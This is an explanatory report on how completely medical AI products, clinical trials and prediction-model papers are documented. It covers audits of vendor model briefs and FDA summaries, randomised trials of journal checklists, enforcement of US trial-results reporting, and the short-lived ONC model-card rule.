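Hospitals often use prediction models that come with their records software. Epic, a large American supplier of this software, gives its customers a "model brief" for each model. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) examined the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, as they stood in March 2021. It checked them against 220 distinct items compiled from 15 reporting guidelines. The median brief reported 39% of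 the items that applied to it.

No company could reasonably be expected to report everything on such a long list, and 77 of the items each came from only one guideline. Scores also varied widely by guideline. The same 12 briefs averaged 74% on a one-page label format for clinicians, 52% on the original model card proposal and 18% on a checklist for running machine-learning software.

The individual gaps are therefore better evidence than the 39%. Lu and colleagues identified 12 items that at least ten of the guidelines requested. All the briefs reported nine of these, including the intended use and the AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. But none reported another of the 12, a measure of uncertainty for the results, such as a confidence interval.

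None of the briefs contained a calibration plot. Four of the 12 described testing on outside data, and four broke down performance by patient group. The reviewers scored generously, so actual reporting was probably worse. For example, they credited an item on testing a model in a new setting when a brief only told customers to contact a support representative. The reviewers agreed on 76% of their judgements, which leaves some doubt about individual items.

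The missing facts can matter a great deal. One brief covered Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that the model had a pooled AUROC of only 0.65 (0.5 is no better than chance) in outside studies.

After Lu and colleagues released an early version of their paper and talked to Epic's data scientists, the company published confidence intervals, its method for filling in missing data and more detail on its algorithms. Epic must have had at least some of this information already, since its staff had to deal with missing data when they built the models.

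### Radiology products in Europe

Prospective buyers may have much less information. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) looked for public information on 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which companies need to sell medical devices in the European Union. All were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category for software that can influence serious medical decisions. The researchers asked 55 questions about each product and gave half credit for partial answers. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

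The vendors of all 14 products at least partly described their system's inputs and outputs. Five named the country where they had collected the training data, and five had published results on how performance varied across demographic groups. None described how it monitored the product for bias. Only one discussed the harm that a wrong result could cause, and it judged that harm negligible.

Much more information was available about products whose vendors had published research. The ten products with open-access papers scored at least 22.7%, and the four without scored at most 11.8%. Research on Transpara, which helps detect breast cancer, included a useful warning for hospitals in Asia. The product performed worse in an Asian setting, possibly because its training data contained too many patients from Western populations.

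These scores measure what an outsider could find fairly quickly. One person did the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website. Fehr and colleagues excluded paywalled papers and papers without a vendor co-author, so independent studies did not raise a product's score. Vendors may also tell regulators and customers far more than they publish.

### Devices authorised in the United States

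The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each AI device it authorises. The company's full submission stays confidential, so the FDA's reviewers may have seen evidence that the summary omits.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, retrieved 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles from an international guideline on trustworthy medical AI. For instance, they credited a summary with fairness if it broke down performance by patient group or described steps to reduce bias. But they first excluded 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence, and calculated their percentages from the other 519. If those exclusions were correct, the rates for all 1,105 are about half as high.

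| Principle | Share of the 519 summaries | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as tests with noisy images | 57.6% | 27% |
| Universality, such as tests at several hospitals | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability, such as tests with clinicians | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability, such as logs and version records | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability, such as highlighting the relevant part of an image | 3.5% | 2% |
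| None of the six | 24.7% | 65% |

Salih and colleagues found no overall improvement over the five years. The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. These trends are also based on the 519 summaries, so they could change if the team excluded more summaries in some years than in others.

Other audits were narrower. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices. Only 4.5% had public information on the demographics of study participants, and 8.7% had a reported bias assessment. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices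 that put the figure at 3.6%, so reporting seems to have improved, but about five out of six of the 2024 summaries still lacked this information. Fewer than a fifth of the 2024 summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of sick and healthy patients that a device classifies correctly.

Buyers who look in research papers for the missing subgroup results often won't find them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 83 reported how well the product worked for any such group. Some studies may have had too few patients in a group for a reliable result. But most of the researchers had recorded their patients' demographics, so many could probably have done the analysis or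 explained why they didn't.

### The items most often missing

The table shows the share of documents that reported each item. Differences within a row may come from the scoring rules. A dash means the audits named here give no comparable figure.

| Item | Trial reports | Prediction-model papers | Product documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version, or the full model | 20% (Martindale and colleagues); 23% (Ko and colleagues) | 5% (Andaur Navarro and colleagues) | 45% (Lu and colleagues) |
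| Handling of poor-quality or missing data | 63% (Martindale and colleagues); 0% (Ko and colleagues) | 29% (Andaur Navarro and colleagues) | 50% (Lu and colleagues) |
| Analysis of errors | 77% (Martindale and colleagues); 36% (Ko and colleagues) | – | Under 10% (Lu and colleagues) |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% in both audits | – | – |
| Calibration | – | 13% (Andaur Navarro and colleagues) | 0% (Lu and colleagues) |
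| Uncertainty in the performance figures | – | – | 0% (Lu and colleagues) |
| Performance by patient group, or other evidence on fairness | – | – | 33% (Lu and colleagues); 36% (Fehr and colleagues); 12% of all summaries (Salih and colleagues) |

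## Experiments and before-and-after studies of checklists in medicine

It is unclear whether CONSORT-AI made trial reports more complete, because authors chose whether to use it. Researchers have studied older medical checklists with better methods, including randomised trials.

The results depend on what a journal does with its checklist. Many journals only recommend or require one in their instructions to authors. Some also collect a form on which authors state where each item appears in the manuscript, but this doesn't enforce the checklist unless someone compares the form with the manuscript. A few have someone check the manuscript and send it back with a list of what is missing.

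### Journals that endorse a guideline

The easiest study to do compares trial reports in journals that endorse a guideline with reports in journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of such studies by Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The full review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes Turner and colleagues looked at, which included each of the 22 items on the 2001 version of CONSORT, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

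One of the largest differences was in reporting of allocation concealment, which means hiding the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients. Without it, a doctor could steer sicker patients away from one of the treatments. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of reports in other journals did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would, and almost half would still lack an adequate description. Endorsement made no difference to how often authors described the treatments.

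None of these studies was a randomised trial, so the differences may have other causes. The most obvious is journal quality. A prestigious journal may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, but it may also have more editors, better statistical review and more experienced authors. *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials*, for example, found that journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often others cite their papers) published more complete abstracts.

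Studies that compare only a few journals are especially prone to confounding. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* describes an early study in which reports improved more in three journals that adopted the CONSORT checklist (*The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) than in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which didn't. With only one comparison journal, any change specific to that journal would look like an effect of CONSORT.

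Reporting has also improved over time in journals that don't endorse a reporting checklist. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* scored abstracts from before and after CONSORT for Abstracts, a 2008 checklist for abstracts of trial reports. The average score rose from 38.4% to 45.4%. In the later period, journals that endorsed the checklist averaged 45.9%, and those that didn't averaged 45.4%. Anyone who studied only the endorsing journals would have attributed the improvement to endorsement, even though other journals improved too.

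Turner and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Three of the five were leaders of the CONSORT group, yet they conclude only that endorsement of their own guideline "may benefit" completeness. They also point out that endorsement has been a weak intervention. Their definition covers everything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory form, and they couldn't find out how often editors checked whether authors had complied.

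Many journals still don't require authors to follow CONSORT. In the survey just mentioned, only 6 of the 43 family medicine journals did. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (2025) cites a similar survey of 62 kidney journals, in which 17.7% required it. Among the leading kidney journals, the wording ranges from "must upload" the checklist to encouraging authors to comply.

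A journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline can lead more authors to cite it without much changing what they report. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared animal studies from anaesthesia journals that endorsed a guideline with studies from journals that didn't. In the endorsing journals, 59% of articles mentioned using a guideline, compared with 0.8% in the others. Reporting of most individual items did not differ significantly, and authors in the endorsing journals were less likely to describe how they had randomly assigned animals to groups.

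There is hardly any evidence about guidelines other than CONSORT. By 2014, researchers had evaluated journal endorsement for only 7 of 101 such guidelines, and had evaluated most checklist items only once.

A newer study, *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties* (2026), rated how strictly the policies of 20 journals enforce reporting guidelines and measured how often their papers used one. *JAMA Ophthalmology*, which requires a checklist and verifies it during peer review, had by far the highest rate of use, with a confidence interval of 94% to 100%. Two other journals got the same top enforcement rating because they make a checklist mandatory, but only 17% and 7% of their papers used a guideline. Those rates are no better than the 3% to 18% at journals that only refer authors to general editorial recommendations.

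This fits the idea that checking is what matters, but *JAMA Ophthalmology* is only one journal and may differ from the others in many ways. The anaesthesia study also shows that researchers can use a guideline without reporting everything in it.

### Before and after a new checklist

Studies that follow the same journals over time partly avoid the problem of journal quality, because they compare each journal with its own past. The general upward trend can still distort their results unless the researchers also follow journals that didn't change their policy.

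Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared papers on clinical prediction models in seven leading general medical journals before and after the TRIPOD checklist came out in 2015. The 32 papers from the three years before reported an average of 74% of the checklist's items, and the 38 papers from the two years after reported an average of 76%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7, so a large improvement is unlikely.

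Reporting improved on 16 items, got worse on 17 and stayed the same on 3. For example, the share of papers presenting the full model rose from 27% to 42%, but the share properly describing the study participants fell from 50% to 37%. With so few papers, much of this could be due to chance.

Three of the seven journals required authors to follow the checklist and submit a completed form, but their papers were no more complete than those in the other four. This is limited evidence against forms, because the researchers recorded the journals' policies when they wrote their paper, and some journals may have introduced the requirement after publishing the papers in the sample. These journals also started from a high level of completeness, nearly twice the median in Andaur Navarro and colleagues' audit, so they may have had less room to improve.

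New instructions can have equally little effect even when editors already know about the problem. After a 2016 audit drew attention to poor statistical reporting in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, the journal's publisher added several required or strongly encouraged practices to the instructions for authors. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* (2023) examined 580 papers that the journal published in 2019 and 2020. Several practices were unchanged or worse. For example, 40% of the papers didn't define their threshold for statistical significance.

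### Journals that enforced a checklist

The best non-randomised study is Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues' *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (2012). It is an interrupted time series, a method in which researchers extend the trend from before a change and compare that prediction with what happened. A gradual improvement already under way therefore doesn't count as an effect.

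Hopewell and colleagues counted how many of nine items abstracts in five leading general medical journals reported before and after the publication of the CONSORT for Abstracts checklist. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* had an active policy of enforcing the checklist, while *The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* did not. In the two enforcing journals, the average abstract immediately gained 1.5 items. After 23 months it reported 5.41 items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted, which implies a prediction of about 3.5. The other three journals showed no such increase.

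A general trend can't easily explain the sudden jump, and neither can prestige, because all five journals are prestigious. But the journals chose their own policies, and editors who decide to enforce a checklist may care more about reporting and may have made other changes at the same time. Even with enforcement, the average abstract lacked more than a third of the items. *Reporting quality of randomised controlled trial abstracts* (2016) later found that adherence was incomplete at the five general medical journals with the highest impact factors and differed substantially between them.

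From May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals required life science authors to complete a checklist when revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics that other publishers released at about the same time. The researchers removed names and dates from the papers so that scorers could not easily tell which group each one came from.

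The main outcome was whether a paper on animal experiments covered random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which group an animal is in), calculation of the sample size, and exclusion of animals from the analysis. None of 203 *Nature* papers covered all four before the change, but 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterwards. In the matched journals, one paper did in each period.

| Matter covered in papers on animal experiments | Nature journals before | Nature journals after | Matched journals after |
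|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Excluded animals | 14% | 31% | 12% |

The 16.4% figure understates the checklist's effect because it counts only papers that covered all four items. The researchers had set a target of 80%. If the items were independent, about 95% of papers would have to cover each one to reach that target.

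Most of the improvement came from authors stating that they had not taken a precaution, so the checklist improved the reports much more than the experiments. After the change, 64% of the papers mentioned a sample size calculation, but only about 15% reported having done one. Blinding was mentioned in 63% and used in only 23%, according to the papers. Knowing that a study was not blinded is still better for readers than having to guess.

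Because the study used matched papers, a general trend is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most of the four items did show signs of continuing improvement in both groups, so some of the later gains may not have come from the policy. Another study of the same checklist, *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, used *Cell* as the comparison. When the researchers combined the two journals, more papers reported the sex of the animals in 2015 than in 2013. Neither journal showed a clear change alone, so the researchers did not attribute the increase solely to the checklist.

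It isn't clear whether the *Nature* policy counts as form-filling or as checking. The researchers describe considerable investment in working with authors to get the checklist completed. But they never saw the forms, so they couldn't tell whether editors had accepted incomplete ones, or whether authors and editors had thought a paper complied when the scorers did not.

### Randomised trials of forms and templates

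Randomising manuscripts should balance the groups for journal prestige, author care and general trends. The largest trial of a completed form is Hair, Macleod and colleagues' *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), known as IICARus. It tested the checklist from ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments, at *PLOS ONE*.

Hair and colleagues randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015. For half of them, the journal told authors that the manuscript could not proceed until they completed the checklist and gave the page for each item. It reminded those who didn't respond, but let the manuscript go ahead if they still sent nothing. Nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know a trial was under way.

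The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained reviewers scored each against the guideline's 38 subitems. No paper reported everything. The median paper covered 39.5% of the relevant subitems in the group that had to send a form and 36.8% in the control group. Reporting improved significantly on only one subitem, from 52.1% to 74.1%. That subitem covers the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and lighting.

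The form may have had a small effect on other subitems. In the published table, the form group had a higher rate for 29 of the 38, but only living conditions rose by more than 7 percentage points. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect changes of about 20 points on a single subitem, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. In a further, unplanned analysis, the share of papers stating whether the animals were randomly assigned rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, while the share reporting blinded assessment barely changed (18.8% and 19.2%).

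The form also slowed things down. Manuscripts in that group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

A form may have so little effect partly because authors can complete it without changing the paper. In *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023), a review of Danish research, 18 of 250 studies from 2018 stated that they complied with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist. The reviewers found mismatches between these checklists and the papers, and important details about the animals' health and welfare were absent or marked "not relevant".

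Timing may be another reason, because authors have finished writing a manuscript by the time they submit it. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, describe a pilot study in which 20 authors filled in a checklist as part of submitting to *BMJ Open*. Only five then added information to their methods sections. The share of items reported in those five manuscripts rose from 63% to 74%, but the average gain across all 20 was less than 3 percentage points.

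Struthers and colleagues therefore tried to help authors earlier. They randomised 130 lead authors who were starting to write up a study. Half received a Word template containing the guideline's items, with explanations and examples, and the other half received a recommendation of which guideline to use. Only 37 authors returned a finished manuscript. The average manuscript fully reported 57% of the items with the template and 50% without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 18.4 percentage points, so the template may have helped a lot or not at all. The authors who finished may also have been unusually committed, which would make the result harder to apply to others.

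Struthers and colleagues also describe two trials of online writing aids for CONSORT. In one, the aid helped students who wrote sections of a trial report during a supervised session. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016) tested a similar aid across 46 journals after authors had submitted their manuscripts, and found that it made no difference. The researchers had to exclude some studies that authors had registered by mistake, so their estimate was less precise than planned. These results suggest that writing aids can work when authors sit down and use them, which a journal can't easily arrange.

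### Reminding peer reviewers

Journals send manuscripts to outside experts for peer review, so asking these reviewers to look for missing items would take few extra resources. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two randomised trials. Reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email listing ten important items that authors often leave out. The email asked them to check for each item and request any that were missing.

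One trial covered reports of trial results at seven journals. The journals published 243 of the 510 randomised manuscripts. These reported an average of 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). The other trial covered protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial, at *BMJ Open*. The 178 published protocols reported an average of 46.1% of the items with the email and 45.6% without it, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3).

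These null results are more informative than the one for templates because their confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit. Speich and colleagues considered whether the trial reports were already too good to improve much, but that can't explain the result for protocols, which left out more than half of the items.

Speich and colleagues offer several explanations. Reviewers are unpaid and busy, and they may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for missing information that authors then didn't add. The published results don't show which explanations are correct, because Speich and colleagues had not yet analysed the reviewers' comments. They also cite a trial in which reviewers were given the main outcome that researchers had registered before starting their study. Published outcomes were no more likely to match the registered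 ones as a result.

### Having an expert check the manuscript

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), one person who knew the CONSORT guideline well checked the reporting. The trial included 24 reports of randomised trials that *BMJ Open* had already sent out for peer review. Authors in both groups had submitted a completed CONSORT form, so the trial tested what checking adds to the form.

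A PhD student who had spent two years working on reporting guidelines checked 12 of the manuscripts. He used the form to find the text for each of eight core items, such as blinding and the number of participants in each analysis, and then wrote a report with precise requests. For instance, if authors had only called their trial "double-blind", he asked them to state who was blinded and gave them a sample sentence. The editor sent the report to the authors with the usual peer reviews. The other 12 manuscripts got only the usual peer reviews.

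Before peer review, the manuscripts adequately reported an average of about 4.6 of the eight items, although all of them came with a completed form. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a completed form doesn't guarantee adequate reporting.

After revision, two researchers who didn't know which group each manuscript was in scored the manuscripts again. Manuscripts averaged 7.01 items with the expert check and 5.68 without it. Adjusted for the starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised, six reached the full eight items and two more improved. Of the nine in the control group, three improved slightly, and the only one with a full score already had it before revision.

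The main result depends partly on an odd assumption. The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, so these had no revised versions to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each one a score of eight minus its original score, so a manuscript that reported two items counted as reporting six. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. That may be true, but rejection doesn't make the report more complete. Leaving out the rejected manuscripts increases the difference to 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75).

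The effect disappears (0.03 items) under the least favourable assumption, that the rejected control manuscripts would have become perfect and the rejected checked ones would not have improved. Blanco and colleagues reasonably call this very unlikely, since none of the revised control manuscripts improved that much. Still, the trial was so small that assumptions about six manuscripts can change its result.

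In an earlier randomised trial, from 2011, a statistician carried out an extra review using reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues class the results of both this trial and the one by Blanco and colleagues as strong improvements, but Blanco and colleagues describe the 2011 result as only slightly positive and smaller than expected. The more cautious description deserves more weight because Erik Cobo worked on both trials and had no obvious reason to play down his own result.

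### Whether checking matters most

The table shows the main randomised trials on a common scale. The trials used different guidelines, items and scoring rules, so the differences between groups within a trial are more meaningful than the scores themselves.

| Trial | What the journal or researchers did | Manuscripts scored | Score with it | Score without it | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
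|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Asked authors for a completed form | 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) | 2.7 (none given) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Gave authors a writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminded peer reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminded peer reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
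| Blanco and colleagues | Had an expert check and request changes | 24, including 6 with assumed scores | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for starting score |

The expert check has by far the largest estimated effect, and the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero. The time series on abstracts also supports it. The evidence that forms do little is stronger than the evidence for the expert check, because it comes from a large trial and because the manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* trial were so incomplete when submitted.

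But the case for checking depends heavily on 24 manuscripts at one journal, where one person did the checks. The true effect could be as small as 4 points, and the reminder trial doesn't rule out that reminders have an effect of that size on trial reports. The inconclusive trial of templates is the only trial described here that is more recent than those of Blanco and Speich and their colleagues. Nobody appears to have repeated the expert check on a larger scale.

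It is also unclear which part of the check was effective. Authors received a specific request, with an example to copy, from an editor who had yet to decide whether to publish their paper. A reviewer's general comment that the methods need more detail gives authors much less to act on. *Nature* also sent its checklist during revision, when authors had a strong reason to cooperate, whereas *PLOS ONE* asked for its form at the start. The *Nature* results could therefore mean that a form works even without a thorough check if it comes at the right moment, or equally that *Nature*'s editors were checking more than outsiders can see. A trial that gave some authors a form at revision and others a form plus an expert check would help to distinguish these explanations.

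Blanco and colleagues also scored only the eight items that the student had checked, out of the 37 in CONSORT at the time. Authors who receive eight requests may do nothing about the other 29. Like any completeness check, this one couldn't show whether the added information was true.

The main practical obstacle is time, since checking just those eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on animal research when the IICARus trial began. Checking them all at that rate would have taken around 7,250 hours a year, which is full-time work for about four people. Blanco and colleagues suggest that trained editorial staff or outside consultants could do the work, and that journals could concentrate on the items authors most often report badly. The journal *Trials* already uses expert reviewers of this kind.

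## What happened when disclosure became a legal duty

Journals can reject a badly reported paper, but they have no power over researchers who never submit. Governments can require publication and punish those who don't comply. The longest record of this approach is in the United States, where the law has required researchers to publish the results of many clinical trials since 2007. Comparable duties for AI are much newer. A US rule on predictive tools in hospital software applied from January 2025, and California's law on frontier AI took effect a year later.

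### Who must post trial results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 covers trials of the drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It leaves out observational studies, the earliest drug trials (phase 1) and feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the 500,000 or more studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry, fall outside the law.

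Each trial has one responsible party, usually the sponsor that started it. That party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must also submit summary results and side effects within a year of the last participant's final visit for the trial's main outcome (the "primary completion date"). It can apply for a delay if the FDA hasn't yet approved the product or the new use being tested.

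For the first ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question by defining covered trials in terms of specific registry fields, and the first trials under it were due to report in January 2018. The rule also confirmed that the FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. The maximum is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, and the government can also withhold research grants.

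### How many sponsors complied

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and used the new definition to identify the 4,209 trials that should have reported results by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of them, late for another 22.9%, and not at all for the remaining 1,523 (36.2%). The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018, only six months after the first deadlines.

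Later figures are similar. CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* estimates that about 60% of trials completed between January 2017 and January 2021 missed the deadline, and that more than 30% had still not reported. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be covered.

The drop from 36.2% to 29.6% is weak evidence that sponsors have become more diligent. The FDA used its own method to decide which studies were covered, and sponsors of the older trials have had several more years to report late. The on-time rate is a better guide because late reports can't raise it. It was about 40% in both earlier counts.

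Results are much more complete for trials that companies use to get a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 trials subject to them. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this was true of one in six.

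That is a striking change, but the study had no comparison group, and six unfavourable trials are very few. These companies also had strong reasons to keep their paperwork in order because they were asking the FDA to approve a product. A university testing an old drug has no such application pending. Even companies with approved drugs are often slow to report results. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Some of those delays may have been lawful, since sponsors can postpone reporting on unapproved products.

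When sponsors do report, readers get a good record. Sponsors enter results in a fixed tabular format, and staff at the National Library of Medicine check each submission for quality. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found registry entries more complete in many respects than journal articles about the same kind of trial. For some trials, the results appear only in the registry.

### Why sponsors fail to report

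Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" when the agency published its 2026 figure. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on an FDA law blog, disagree. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible for reporting, and sponsors that no longer exist.

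The data fit a lack of administrative capacity better than deliberate concealment. Companies have the most to gain from hiding a failed drug, yet DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre when he wrote *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, also points out that large companies have departments for this work and many academic medical centres don't.

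However, once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it. Some of these companies may have had something to hide, though others may simply have closed.

### Fines on paper

The FDA normally begins with a "pre-notice", a letter that invites the sponsor to comply. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before it risks a fine. A sponsor can therefore miss the deadline for posting results by years and still expect to pay nothing, provided it posts them within those 30 days.

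Few sponsors ever receive a notice. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed the same eight formal notices and no fines in July 2026. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

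The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to impose fines and publish its pre-notices. The agency agreed to publish them but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States* puts the uncollected fines at $62 billion. That figure shows how large the fines could be under the law, but the government could never have collected that much, because sponsors would have posted their results long before they owed such sums.

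FDA notices seem to work when the agency sends them. CenterWatch describes research, led by Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and based on a freedom of information request, in which sponsors who received a notice took a median of three weeks to post their results. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* adds that most sponsors in breach had received no notice. The FDA chooses whom to contact, so a notice might have less effect on a sponsor that has lost its records or staff. Still, the sponsors it contacted had already missed a one-year deadline, so the three-week median suggests that many of them already had the data.

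On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, together responsible for over 3,000 trials. That is many times the number of pre-notices it had sent in the previous 13 years. Counting how many recipients then posted results would be the best available test of whether an informal reminder is enough.

Pressure from outsiders has had less effect so far. UAEM wrote to sponsors with poor records and reported in its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably and others got worse. There was no comparison group, and a change this small could easily have happened without the letters.

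### Model cards for hospital software

The US government also tried to make developers describe predictive tools in hospital software. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, so a condition of certification affects nearly all of them.

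From January 2025, developers whose certified software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what these covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was meant for, and its known risks and limits
- the data it had learned from
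- how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. ONC called the attributes the "AI model card" requirements. In 2021, Lu and colleagues had found Epic's voluntary briefs patchy on several subjects that these requirements covered, including validation.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how fully developers completed these cards or whether clinicians read them. The rule made such a study difficult because it required developers to show the attributes to users of the software but not to the public. To collect them, a researcher would have needed hospitals or vendors to cooperate, whereas anyone can download the trial registry.

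In December 2025 the government proposed abolishing the requirement. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

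The final rule, announced on October 26, 2026, was much narrower than the overhaul ONC had first planned. It removed only 14 criteria, Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still dropped the model cards, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole package, not just from dropping the cards.

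According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and a few amendments follow on January 1, 2027. So the duty will have lasted about two years.

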